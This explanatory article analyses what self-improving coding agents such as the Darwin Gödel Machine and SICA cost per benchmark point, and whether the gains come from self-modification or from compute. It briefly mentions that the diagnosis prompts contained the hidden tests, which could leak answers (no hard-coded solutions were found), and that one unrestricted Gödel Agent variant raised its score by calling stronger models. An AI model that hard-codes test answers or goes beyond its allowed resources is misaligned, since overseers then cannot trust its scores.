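# What self-improving coding agents cost per benchmark point, and whether compute or self-improvement produces the gain

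## How an archive-based run works and how its cost is counted

A self-improving coding agent is an AI system that writes software, including its own code. It consists of a language model, which reads and produces text, and an agent scaffold, the ordinary code around the model. The scaffold contains the instructions given to the model (prompts), the means to run commands and change files (tools) and the order of steps (the workflow). The model alone can only propose a fix for a bug, so the scaffold opens the file, applies the fix and runs the tests.

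In the best-documented experiments with such agents, only the scaffold changes. The language model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same throughout the run. Any gain in score comes from using the same model differently, which can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in one set of software bugs with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

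In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the agents themselves look for a better scaffold. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each rewrite on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks. It keeps the working versions in an archive and creates later versions from any of them. One run cost about $22,000 and raised the score on the benchmark SWE-bench from 20% to 50%.

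Dividing the dollars by the points gives a cost per point. But a run like this makes an enormous number of model calls, and researchers know other ways to use model calls to raise a score. To determine whether self-improvement produced the 30-point gain, one has to know what the money was spent on.

### One iteration

The run starts from a single agent that Zhang and colleagues kept deliberately simple. It has a tool for shell commands and an editor that can display or overwrite a whole file but cannot change a single line. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' code repository *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), this agent is one main Python file, a folder of tools and a folder of prompts. A separate program, which the agents cannot modify, runs the search.

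Each iteration begins when the outer program draws a parent from the archive. Always drawing the best agent would ignore weaker ones that might lead somewhere, and drawing at random would waste most of the budget. The DGM's rule is a compromise. Let $\alpha_i$ be agent $i$'s score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

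and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The left-hand factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at a score of 50%, approaches 1 well above that and approaches 0 well below. The 10 sets how steep the S is. The right-hand factor shrinks as an agent accumulates working children.

Suppose an archive holds two agents. One scores 50% and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.100. The other scores 30% and has no working children, so its weight is 0.119 × 1 = 0.119. The weaker agent is therefore selected 54% of the time. Once it has produced one working child, its weight halves to 0.060, and the stronger agent's chance of being selected rises to 63%. Every agent keeps some chance of being selected unless it has a perfect score, in which case it is excluded from the draw.

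The DGM then has a different model, OpenAI's o1, diagnose one of the parent's failures. The prompt contains the parent's source code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted fix, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results. o1 must choose one improvement that would help on any codebase and write it up as a feature request. Because the prompt includes the hidden tests, a request could leak an answer, but Zhang and colleagues read through logs and modifications and found no hard-coded solutions. The run was not entirely self-improvement, because o1 proposed the changes and the parent programmed them. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to an agent that diagnoses itself, but they did not run one.

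The parent then works on the feature request as it would on any other coding task, except that the codebase is its own. That is one self-modification step, and it yields one child. Along the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, one such step let the editor display a chosen range of lines, and a later one let it replace a single passage of text. Another made the agent try again, up to three attempts in all, whenever its fix was empty or touched only test files. An edit of that last kind can raise the score, and it also makes some later task evaluations dearer, because each extra attempt means more model calls. (A task evaluation is one agent's attempt at one benchmark task, scored as solved or not.)

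Finally, the outer program tests the child and discards it if it does not run or can no longer edit code. Every other child enters the archive, including those that score below their parents. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children passed this check, or about 41 of the 80 produced over 80 iterations. The other 39 or so still added to the cost of the run.

Zhang and colleagues call this self-improvement on the explicit assumption that as an agent gets better at benchmark coding tasks, it also gets better at editing its own code, which is itself a coding task. If they are right, gains can compound, because better editors produce still better editors. Otherwise, a child still inherits its parent's improved code, but the parent's higher benchmark skill doesn't make the next edit better.

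### What the scores measure

SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that the DGM used, contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. It must change the code to pass two groups of tests that it does not see: those that failed before the fix and those that already passed. OpenAI assembled the set with SWE-bench's creators after 93 developers had screened 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Most of the tasks are small; the screeners estimated that an experienced developer would need under fifteen minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

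OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 points on the full benchmark that are nearly impossible to gain, whatever the spending. A run that ended at 50% was still some way below the limit this puts on scores.

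OpenAI also found that recent models could reproduce the official fixes to some tasks from memory. All four tasks it used as examples are in the DGM's test set, though the models it examined are newer than the one in the DGM run. Because the DGM's model was frozen, any fixes it had memorised were available throughout the run. Contamination should therefore distort the level of the scores more than the gain, unless a better scaffold draws out more of what the model has memorised.

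Polyglot, the DGM's other benchmark, comes from the makers of Aider, an open-source coding assistant. Aider (2024) ran seven language models on 697 practice exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved. Most Polyglot tasks require writing one file from scratch, while a SWE-bench task may require changes to several files of a large project. Aider's leaderboard gives a model the test results after a failed first attempt and allows one more try. The DGM's agents did not get this second attempt, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

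Testing every child on every task would have been very expensive, so the DGM tests them in stages. On SWE-bench, each child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it still works. Children that pass attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. On Polyglot, each child first attempts 10 tasks, and those that score above 40% move on to a 50-task set.

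A SWE-bench child is therefore evaluated on 10, 60 or 200 tasks depending on how well it does, so an archive full of strong agents is more expensive to extend than one full of weak agents. Scores are also more precise at the later stages, since one task changes the score by 1.7 points on 60 tasks and by half a point on 200. Zhang and colleagues based the 50-task stage on an existing smaller set, which Princeton HAL recommends on its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page as cheaper to run. Going by their published task lists, the 200 tasks cover only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, with 153 tasks from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy.

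### From model calls to a bill

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word, and they charge more for output than for input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the DGM's SWE-bench agents, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Input usually makes up most of an agent's bill, even though each output token costs more. The model keeps no record between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the whole task history each time: the instructions, every command so far and its output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges for all of this, as well as for the descriptions of the available tools. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls on one task, each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and the model writes 500 tokens per call. At $3 per million tokens, the input is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30)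 = 930,000 tokens and costs $2.79. At $15 per million, the 15,000 output tokens cost about $0.23. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple the input.

The same tokens can also cost very different amounts. Anthropic lets customers cache the start of a prompt, charging a little more than the normal input price to store it and much less to reuse it. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cache prices ($3.75 per million tokens to store, $0.30 to reuse), the bill in the example falls from $3.02 to about $0.71, with no change in what the agent does. Anthropic also takes 50% off work that can wait for batch processing. The batch discount hasn't changed since the DGM run, but the discount for reusing cached text has grown on some newer models. On a 2026 rate card, Anthropic lists Claude Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.25 per million cached ones, which is forty times less.

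Model choice matters as much to the cost. Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* compares two set-ups on the full Polyglot benchmark. One solved 64.9% of the problems for $36.83, and the other solved 64.0% for $13.29.

For these reasons, a dollar figure alone is a poor measure of how much work a run did. Researchers can measure that work in other units, but each unit also leaves something out.

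| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The bill for model calls, sometimes with rented machines | The model, the discounts and the year's prices behind the bill |
| Tokens | Text sent to and produced by the model | Price differences between input, output and cached tokens; the size of the model; the machines that run the tests |
| Task evaluations | Attempts at benchmark tasks | Diagnoses and self-modification steps; the length of each attempt |
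| CPU-hours | Time on ordinary processors, which run the tools and tests | Model calls to an outside provider |
| GPU-hours | Time on the chips that run a model, where researchers host it themselves | The type of chip and how fully the work occupies it; calls to outside models |

Task evaluations are the fairest unit for comparing two search methods when the model and benchmark stay the same. They are very misleading across benchmarks, because the cost per evaluation varies widely. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 task evaluations cost $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $5 on Polyglot with the smaller model o3-mini. None of these units includes waiting time, and the SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

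### Average and marginal cost per point

A run is usually plotted as a best-so-far curve, which shows the highest score any agent has reached by each stage of the run and so never falls. The average cost per point is total spending divided by the curve's total rise in percentage points. The marginal cost per point is the spending needed at a given stage to gain the next point.

Suppose a run starts at 20%. The first $1,000 raises the best score to 30%, the second $1,000 to 35% and the third to 37%, so the cost per point rises from $100 to $200 and then to $500.

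| Spent so far | Best score | Average cost per point | Marginal cost per point over the last $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30% | $100 | $100 |
| $2,000 | 35% | $133 | $200 |
| $3,000 | 37% | $176 | $500 |

The 17 points cost an average of $176 each. The marginal cost of $500 per point is more useful for deciding whether to spend a fourth $1,000, though the next points will probably cost even more. In a real run, dozens of children may bring no progress before one adds several points at once, so marginal cost is only meaningful over a stretch of the run and must include the cost of the failed children.

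### What it would mean for compute to produce the gain

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account from one of the organisations behind the system, says that DGMs "improve themselves the more compute they are provided". Compute here means the computation a run uses, most of it for model calls. The best-so-far curve does rise with spending, but it would also rise if self-modification contributed nothing and any sensible use of the same money would have done as well.

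The way to tell these apart is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Let $S(C)$ be the best score of the self-modifying run after it has spent $C$, and let $B(C)$ be the score that some other procedure reaches with the same frozen model and the same spending, but without self-modification. Both start from the score $s_0$. The gain then splits in two:

$$S(C)-s_0 = \big[B(C)-s_0\big] + \big[S(C)-B(C)\big]$$

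If the right-hand bracket is close to zero, the same spending without self-modification would have reached about the same score, so compute rather than self-improvement produced the gain. Suppose a run starts at 20% and ends at 50%. If the comparison run reached 48%, self-modification would account for 2 of the 30 points. If the comparison reached only 25%, self-modification would account for 25 points. Self-modification also uses compute, so the dispute is over whether it uses that compute better than the alternatives would.

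Much then depends on what $B$ is. In the no-self-improvement baseline, the starting agent makes every edit while the archive stays in place. Children still inherit their parents' improvements, so this comparison tests only whether better agents make better editors. Repeated sampling drops editing altogether and instead has one fixed agent attempt each task many times, then picks one answer. Even if a self-modifying run beats repeated sampling, self-improvement may not have produced the gain, because a fixed editor might have found equally good scaffolds.

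Whichever $B$ one picks, the comparison has to give both methods the same budget, in dollars, tokens or task evaluations, and let the number of children differ. Giving both methods 80 children does not equalize the budgets, because under staged evaluation the method with the weaker children runs fewer tests.

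## What the Darwin Gödel Machine run cost and what it bought

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 80 iterations on SWE-bench cost $22,000, or $275 per child agent. The best score rose by 30 points, at an average cost of about $733 per point. The final score is based on 200 tasks, so each point represents two tasks, and each extra task the best agent could solve cost about $367.

The estimate appears to cover only charges for model calls. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the machines that ran the agents and the tests, or for their own time. The run cost roughly $1,600 a day over two weeks, with two iterations running at a time. Zhang and colleagues also ran two baselines on SWE-bench, at about $10,000 each. One is the no-self-improvement baseline, and the other is the no-archive baseline, which keeps and edits only the latest working agent. The three runs together cost about $42,000.

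For $22,000, the DGM produced an agent roughly level with OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1, a human-written agent that uses the same Claude model. OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced at the time, and it solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

### Rebuilding the bill

Apart from the totals, the only price Zhang and colleagues publish for SWE-bench is $350 for 60 task evaluations, or $5.83 each. That price and the share of children that could still edit code are enough to roughly reconstruct the bill. The sums below are calculated from the published figures, not taken from a breakdown in the paper.

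About 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) survived, and each of these attempted at least 60 tasks, at a cost of $350 per child. The other 39 attempted at most 10 tasks each, at about $58 per child.

| Item | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-task tests of surviving children | 41 | $350 | $14,350 |
| 10-task tests of failed children | 39 | $58 | $2,275 |
| Remainder: 140-task tests, self-modification steps, diagnoses by o1 | not published | not published | $5,375 |
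| Stated total | | | $22,000 |

On these assumptions, the 10-task and 60-task tests make up three-quarters of the cost. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which compares a newer method with the DGM, also identifies benchmark evaluation as the main cost of both. It estimates $370 for 60 SWE-bench tasks with a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a price of $350 looks plausible.

The remaining $5,375 is harder to divide because the published figures are consistent with either cheap or expensive editing. A strong child's extra 140 tasks cost about $817, so the remainder would pay for six such tests and part of a seventh if editing were free. Editing may well have been cheap. A self-modification step is one coding task on a fairly small codebase, and if each step cost as much as one SWE-bench task, 80 steps would cost only $467. That would still leave enough for six 140-task tests, but nothing for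 o1. If only three children were given the extra 140 tasks, however, about $2,900 would be left, or $37 for each self-modification step and its diagnosis.

Testing the failed children took only about a tenth of the money, less than their number suggests, because their tests were short. Without staged evaluation, testing all 80 children on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop explains the cost of the run, since it produces 80 agents that all need testing. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* attributes most of the cost to the loop, the staged evaluations and the parallel generation of agents. But staging makes the run much cheaper than it would otherwise be, and running two iterations at once shortens the wait without adding agents to test.

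### Why the baselines cost less than half as much

The two baselines provide a check on this method. In each, only 26 of the 80 children (32.5%) could still edit code. Testing those 26 on 60 tasks each would cost $9,100, and testing the other 54 on 10 tasks each would cost $3,150, for a total of $12,250. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the whole run at $10,000, so the reconstruction is at least 22% too high for the baselines, even before including the cost of edits and diagnoses.

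Some of the 54 failed children may have cost nothing to test, for instance because their code did not run. If that were true of all of them, the tests would total $9,100. That would leave $900 for 80 edits and diagnoses, or about $11 each, which is low but possible.

It seems more likely that $350 is too high for weak agents. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents found by the DGM cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They don't say which agent the $350 refers to. The baselines' testing fits within $10,000 only if a 60-task test cost $286 or less. If the DGM's tests also cost $286 each, they would total about $13,600 instead of $16,600, and the unexplained remainder would grow to $8,400. So the reconstruction is off by perhaps a few thousand dollars. It is accurate enough to show that testing was the largest cost,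 but not to determine what an edit cost.

The DGM cost $12,000 more than either baseline, partly because more of its children survived. Each run produced 80 children, but 41 survived in the DGM run, 15 more than in either baseline. Each survivor adds about $292 in testing costs because its evaluation expands from 10 tasks to 60, so the extra survivors account for $4,375, or a little over a third of the gap. A cruder method gives a higher share. The baselines cost $385 per surviving child, and at that rate the 15 extra survivors would account for about $5,800, or nearly half of the gap.

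The rest was presumably spent on 140-task tests and on agents that cost more to run. Both baselines finished below the 40% required for the 140-task test, so they would have needed few of those tests.

A good part of the DGM's higher cost thus comes from producing more agents that work. Counting only the 10-task and 60-task tests, the DGM ran about 2,850 task evaluations and each baseline about 2,100. The two baselines have the same stated cost and the same survival rate, even though one ended at 39% and the other at 23%. This is consistent with cost depending more on the number of surviving agents than on their scores, unless Zhang and colleagues used one rounded figure for both baselines.

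The baseline without self-improvement cost about $526 per point, compared with about $733 for the DGM. But the baseline stopped at 39%, so its average leaves out the points above that level, which cost more than the lower ones in the DGM run.

### Early and late points

Zhang and colleagues plot the best-so-far score but do not tabulate its values. Their code repository links to a Google Drive folder containing the complete model logs. Apart from the starting score of 20.0% and the final 50.0%, the paper's text gives scores for two intermediate agents, numbers 6 and 24, and mentions two iterations at which the score dipped.

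Agent 6 scored 23.3%, which is 14 of the 60 tasks usually given to a surviving child. Agent 24 scored 40.5%, which matches 81 out of 200 tasks but no whole number out of 60, so it must have gone through all three stages of testing, at a cost of about $1,170.

Agents 6 and 24 both came from attempts to let the editor change part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. Agent 6 kept the old edit command and added settings for changing lines or pieces of text. Agent 24 had a new command that replaces one exact passage and makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. Their scores differed by 17 points even though the idea was much the same, so the price of any single step in the curve depends heavily on how the model implements an idea.

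Agent 24's position in the run gives a rough split between early and late spending. The best score was at least 40.5% once this agent existed, so at least 20.5 of the 30 points had been gained and at most 9.5 came later. How much the run had spent by then is less clear, because the paper doesn't explain how it numbers the agents. If the numbers count every child, agent 24 came from iteration 24. If they count only the children in the archive, it was the 24th of 41 survivors, which would put it around iteration 47. The table assumes that every iteration cost $275.

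| If the agent numbers count | Spending up to agent 24 | Cost per point up to agent 24 | Spending afterwards | Cost per point afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every child | $6,600 | at most $322 | $15,400 | at least $1,621 |
| Only children in the archive | about $12,900 | at most $630 | about $9,100 | at least $955 |

Later points cost more on either reading, by a factor of at least 1.5 on one and at least 5 on the other. The true ratio is probably higher, because these figures assume an even $275 per iteration and spending per iteration probably rose during the run. Early children were mostly weak, so they were cheaper to run and rarely qualified for the 140-task test. The comparison covers only two long stretches of one run, so it can't show whether the price per point rose steadily or jumped.

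The final best agent descends from two agents that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. It therefore appeared after iteration 56, by which point the run had cost about $15,400. Stopping there would have saved $6,600 but missed that agent, which added at most 9.5 points to the best score. The best score was still rising in the last 30% of the run, so the final score isn't a ceiling for the method. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

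### The Polyglot run

Zhang and colleagues included Polyglot partly because it is much cheaper than SWE-bench. Evaluating 60 tasks costs $5, or about 8 cents per task, which is one-seventieth of the SWE-bench price. If all 80 child agents had attempted 60 tasks each, the tests would have cost $400.

The actual figure is probably lower. Many children may have missed the 40% threshold on their first 10 tasks, since even the best agent in this run solved 38% of the 50-task set that follows. If every child had stopped after 10 tasks, testing would have cost only $67. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many continued.

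"Darwin Gödel Machine" also doesn't report what the edits cost. The agents used o3-mini only to solve the benchmark tasks. As in the SWE-bench run, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves, and o1 wrote the diagnoses, so moving to a cheaper benchmark left the cost of editing largely unchanged. If a self-modification step cost the same as one SWE-bench task, 80 steps would come to $467, more than the maximum for testing. The whole run would then have cost under $900, plus the diagnoses. This is a guess, but it suggests that editing could be the larger part of the cost on Polyglot, whereas testing is clearly the larger part on SWE-bench.

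Testing becomes the main cost again with the more expensive models used for the benchmark tasks in *Group-Evolving Agents*. The paper puts a full DGM run on Polyglot at about $1,500, with 60 tasks costing $20 or $60 depending on which of two newer Claude models solves them.

### How the choice of score changes the price

Zhang and colleagues measured the Polyglot gain on two sets of tasks. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. They then tested the starting agent and the best agent on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. The run's cost is the same under both measures, so the cost per point is 45% higher on the full benchmark.

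The starting agent scored almost the same on the 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. Nearly all of the difference comes from the best agent, which scored lower on the full benchmark than on the tasks used to select it. Some drop is expected, because the agent with the highest of many scores on 50 tasks is often lucky as well as good, and a scaffold can also become better suited to the tasks used to develop it.

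The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, so its score understates the drop from those tasks to the others. The best agent solved 19 of those 50 during the search and 69 of all 225 afterwards. If it solved 19 of the search tasks again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or about 29%. The same calculation gives 14% for the starting agent, so the gain outside the search tasks is about 14 points.

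| Polyglot score | Gain in points | Cost per point, testing only (at most $400) | Cost per point with 80 edits at $5.83 each (at most $867) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 search tasks | 24.0 | $17 | $36 |
| All 225 tasks | 16.5 | $24 | $53 |
| The other 175 tasks (estimated) | about 14.3 | $28 | $61 |

The DGM's final score also varies from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues ran it three times on Polyglot and report a mean final score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is consistent with scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on a 50-task set. A run that ended at 42% gained 28 points, compared with 24 for a run that ended at 38%, so each point cost about 14% less if both runs cost the same. The choice of tasks therefore affected the cost per point more than the variation between runs did.

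For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues report one run and no score on all 500 tasks. The $733 per point comes from the 200-task set, which includes the 60 tasks that every surviving child attempted. If the gain shrank on the full benchmark in the same proportion as on Polyglot, it would be about 21 points, at about $1,070 each. The shrinkage may well be smaller, because chance affects a score on 200 tasks less than one on 50. Still, the standard error of a 50% score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, and changing the final score by up to that much in either direction would put the cost per point between $657 and $830.

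The 200 tasks do not seem easier than the rest of the benchmark, at least for OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1, which solved 53.0% of the full set and 51.0% of the 200. But the DGM's best agent, unlike OpenHands, was selected for its score on these tasks, so we can infer little from the OpenHands result about how far that agent's score would drop on the other 300. Running the starting agent and the best agent on those 300 would measure the drop for about $3,500 at the published price per task, roughly a sixth of what the DGM run cost.

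## What other self-improvement runs cost

Other researchers have reported costs of about $2 to about $7,000 for having language models rewrite agents, far less than the DGM's $22,000. But these costs include different expenses, and the benchmarks range from school arithmetic to software repair.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes the run most like the DGM's. Its agent, SICA, edits its own Python code, and 15 iterations cost about $7,000 in model charges. SICA ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the DGM's agents did, with o3-mini for a reasoning sub-agent. Its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. Dividing the whole bill by those 36 points gives about $194 per point.

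SICA always has the best agent so far make the next edit, and that agent chooses the improvement itself after looking through the archive. "Best" takes price into account. With $p$ the score between 0 and 1, $c$ the dollars spent per task and $t$ the seconds taken, an agent's utility is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

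In SICA's utility function, saving a dollar or 30 seconds per task counts as much as raising the score by five points. SICA also stops any attempt after 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility. In its run, the average cost per task rose from $1.91 for the starting agent to $2.20 for the agent that scored 53%. The DGM's selection rule doesn't include cost.

The $7,000 also paid for tests on three other benchmarks. One was LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and the other two, which Robeyns and colleagues built, tested editing files and finding definitions in a codebase. Each task cost an average of $2.02 across the 16 agents (the starting one and its 15 successors). Robeyns and colleagues drew 50 tasks each from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. If the other two benchmarks were the same size, the tests cost about $6,470, which leaves about $530 for the edits, or $35 per self-modification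 step. Testing would then make up an even larger share of this bill than of the DGM's.

On the same assumption, a quarter of the testing cost plus all of the editing cost comes to about $2,150, or $60 per SWE-bench point. The true cost is probably higher, because SWE-bench tasks are likely the most expensive of the four kinds. So SICA cost between $60 and $194 per point.

The gain is also uncertain. A score of 53% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and three successive agents near the end of the run scored 44%, 27% and 53%. The 53% is also the highest of 16 scores on the tasks used to guide the search. If the real gain were half as large, the full cost would still be $389 per point, well below the DGM's $733.

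### Searches for better question-answering agents

Two earlier systems cost much less, on much shorter tasks. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, often called ADAS after the paper's title. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, then programs a new one. The new agent runs on the cheaper GPT-3.5, attempts a set of validation questions and joins the archive. This is a similar search through scaffold code, but it isn't self-improvement because the meta agent never changes.

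On ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, one run of 25 iterations cost about $500. The best hand-designed agent scored 8.0% on 60 test questions and the best discovered agent scored 13.7%, so each point gained cost about $88. The 95% intervals around the two scores (about 3 and 4 points either way) overlap, so the true cost per point could be very different.

Hu and colleagues also searched for agents on four question-answering benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school maths in several languages), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They put the cost of "a run" in these domains at about $300.

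*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four benchmarks to test an agent that edits its own program while running, including the code that decides what to edit. GPT-4o makes the edits and GPT-3.5 answers the questions. The paper reports a cost of about $15 for 30 self-improvement steps "across" the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|
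| DROP (F1 score, which gives partial credit) | 65.8 → 79.4 | 64.2 → 80.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0% → 53.4% | 28.0% → 64.2% |
| MMLU | 65.9% → 69.6% | 65.4% → 70.9% |
| GPQA | 31.6% → 34.6% | 29.2% → 34.9% |
| Gains added together | 34.7 points | 64.1 points |

The two columns have different starting points. Hu and colleagues started Meta Agent Search's archive with several hand-designed agents, so the search has to beat the best of them. Gödel Agent starts from a plain instruction to reason step by step. Measured from that lower starting point, Meta Agent Search's gains total 50.2 points. The starting archive also affects the final score. With an empty archive, Meta Agent Search reached 67.5% on MGSM, higher than Gödel Agent.

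Yin and colleagues also tried a version without restrictions. It reached 90.6% on MGSM, mostly by calling stronger models such as GPT-4o, so the result isn't comparable with runs that keep the model frozen.

### Checking the $300 and the $15

*Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of these systems with those of its own. For all four benchmarks together, it reports a total of about $300 for Meta Agent Search and $15 for Gödel Agent.

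The $300 figure may be too low. Hu and colleagues searched each benchmark separately, so "a run" could mean one benchmark, in which case all four cost about $1,200. Hou and colleagues also give 25 iterations, the number for ARC, but the question-answering searches took 30. Hou and colleagues attribute the high cost to GPT-4's design work, whereas Hu and colleagues name GPT-3.5 calls during testing as the main expense.

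Yin and colleagues do report the $15 figure, but they ran six separate cycles on each benchmark. If $15 covers one cycle on all four benchmarks, six cycles cost $90, and Meta Agent Search would then be 3 to 13 times as expensive as Gödel Agent, rather than 20 times. Some cycles also leave the agent worse than it started, as happened in 14 of 100 trials on MGSM.

Even for one cycle, $15 is surprisingly little. A full validation test after each of the 30 steps would mean about 16,000 attempts across the four benchmarks, so each attempt would have to cost less than a tenth of a cent. At GPT-3.5's price of $1.50 per million output tokens, that buys around 600 tokens. The best agents that Gödel Agent found request five worked answers to every question, or 15 on DROP, which would leave only about 120 tokens per answer, or 40 on DROP. So either Gödel Agent ran full tests on only a few of its steps,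 or the $15 covers less than the wording suggests.

Hou and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.20 for their system, MARS, which goes through its failures once and adds advice to the prompt without changing any code. The estimate covers analyzing the failures and writing the advice, but not the attempts that produced the failures or the tests used to choose between versions of the advice. Some of the gain may also come from fixing a weak baseline. Before the advice, GPT-3.5 scored 18.2% on GPQA with a majority vote over several answers, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among the four options. Hu and colleagues measured 30.5% for the same method and model.

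### The runs side by side

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the DGM by letting agents also rewrite the part of the program that produces the edits. The Decoder's article *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the Polyglot score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, or 18.3 points, but doesn't give the cost. The table marks whatever the article omits as "missing".

| Run | Models (editing; solving) | Benchmark | Iterations | Score | Stated cost and what it covers | Cost per point |
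|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with o1; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | 80 | 20% → 50% | $22,000, apparently model calls only | $733 |
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with o3-mini for both | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 15 | 17% → 53% | about $7,000, model calls for four benchmarks | $194, or perhaps as little as $60 |
| Meta Agent Search | GPT-4; GPT-3.5 | ARC, 60 questions | 25 | 8.0% → 13.7% | about $500, search and testing | $88 |
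| Meta Agent Search | GPT-4o; GPT-3.5 | DROP, MGSM, MMLU, GPQA | 30 on each | 34.7 points in total | about $300, for one benchmark or all four | $9 or $35 |
| Gödel Agent | GPT-4o; GPT-3.5 | DROP, MGSM, MMLU, GPQA | up to 30 per cycle | 64.1 points in total | about $15, probably for one cycle of six | $0.23, or $1.40 for six cycles |
| MARS | GPT-3.5 for both | DROP, MGSM, MMLU, GPQA | 1 | 43.6 points in total | about $2.20, without testing | $0.05 |
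| Hyperagents | missing | Polyglot | missing | 8.4% → 26.7% | missing | missing |

The MARS row uses the majority-vote method, the strongest of its four starting methods on three of the benchmarks. For the rows with four benchmarks, the cost per point is the total bill divided by the total gain. This makes the crude assumption that a point on DROP is equal to a point on GPQA.

### Why the prices differ so much

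The number of tests explains little of the spread in cost. The DGM made about 2,850 task evaluations in its first two stages of testing. SICA made about 3,200 if each agent faced 200 tasks. Meta Agent Search made at least 3,840 for a single question-answering benchmark and about 10,000 on ARC, where every discovered agent attempted 20 validation and 60 test questions five times each.

The cost of one attempt varies far more. It was $5.83 on SWE-bench in the DGM run and averaged $2.02 across SICA's four benchmarks. On ARC it was at most about 5 cents, assuming the entire $500 was spent on testing.

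Part of that gap comes from task length. SICA's starting agent used about 240,000 tokens per task because it had to open files, run commands and carry the results forward. A question-answering agent may need only one short call, although discovered agents often use more. The best discovered agent on ARC writes five candidate solutions, collects several rounds of criticism and revises each candidate up to three times, which can take 41 calls per puzzle.

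Model prices account for another part of the difference. GPT-3.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. At GPT-3.5's prices, SICA's 240,000 tokens would have cost between $0.12 and $0.36 instead of $1.91. That would make an attempt 5 to 16 times cheaper, compared with a total difference from ARC of nearly 40 times. Prices also change quickly. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o mini was better than GPT-3.5 at less than a third of the price, so the same search could soon have cost about $100 instead of $300.

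When two runs use the same benchmark, the number of tasks per test matters more to their cost. SICA tested 16 agents on 50 SWE-bench tasks each, for a total of 800 attempts, less than a third as many as the DGM. Testing on fewer tasks saves money but makes each score less precise.

A search can also skip the full test for weak children. Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* describes a tool that borrows the DGM's method of choosing parents but adds a filter. Before the full test, the tool runs each child on only the failures that the editing model had just seen, and discards the child if it fixes none. Imbue says this has often made a search more than ten times as efficient in time and money, but does not publish what a run cost.

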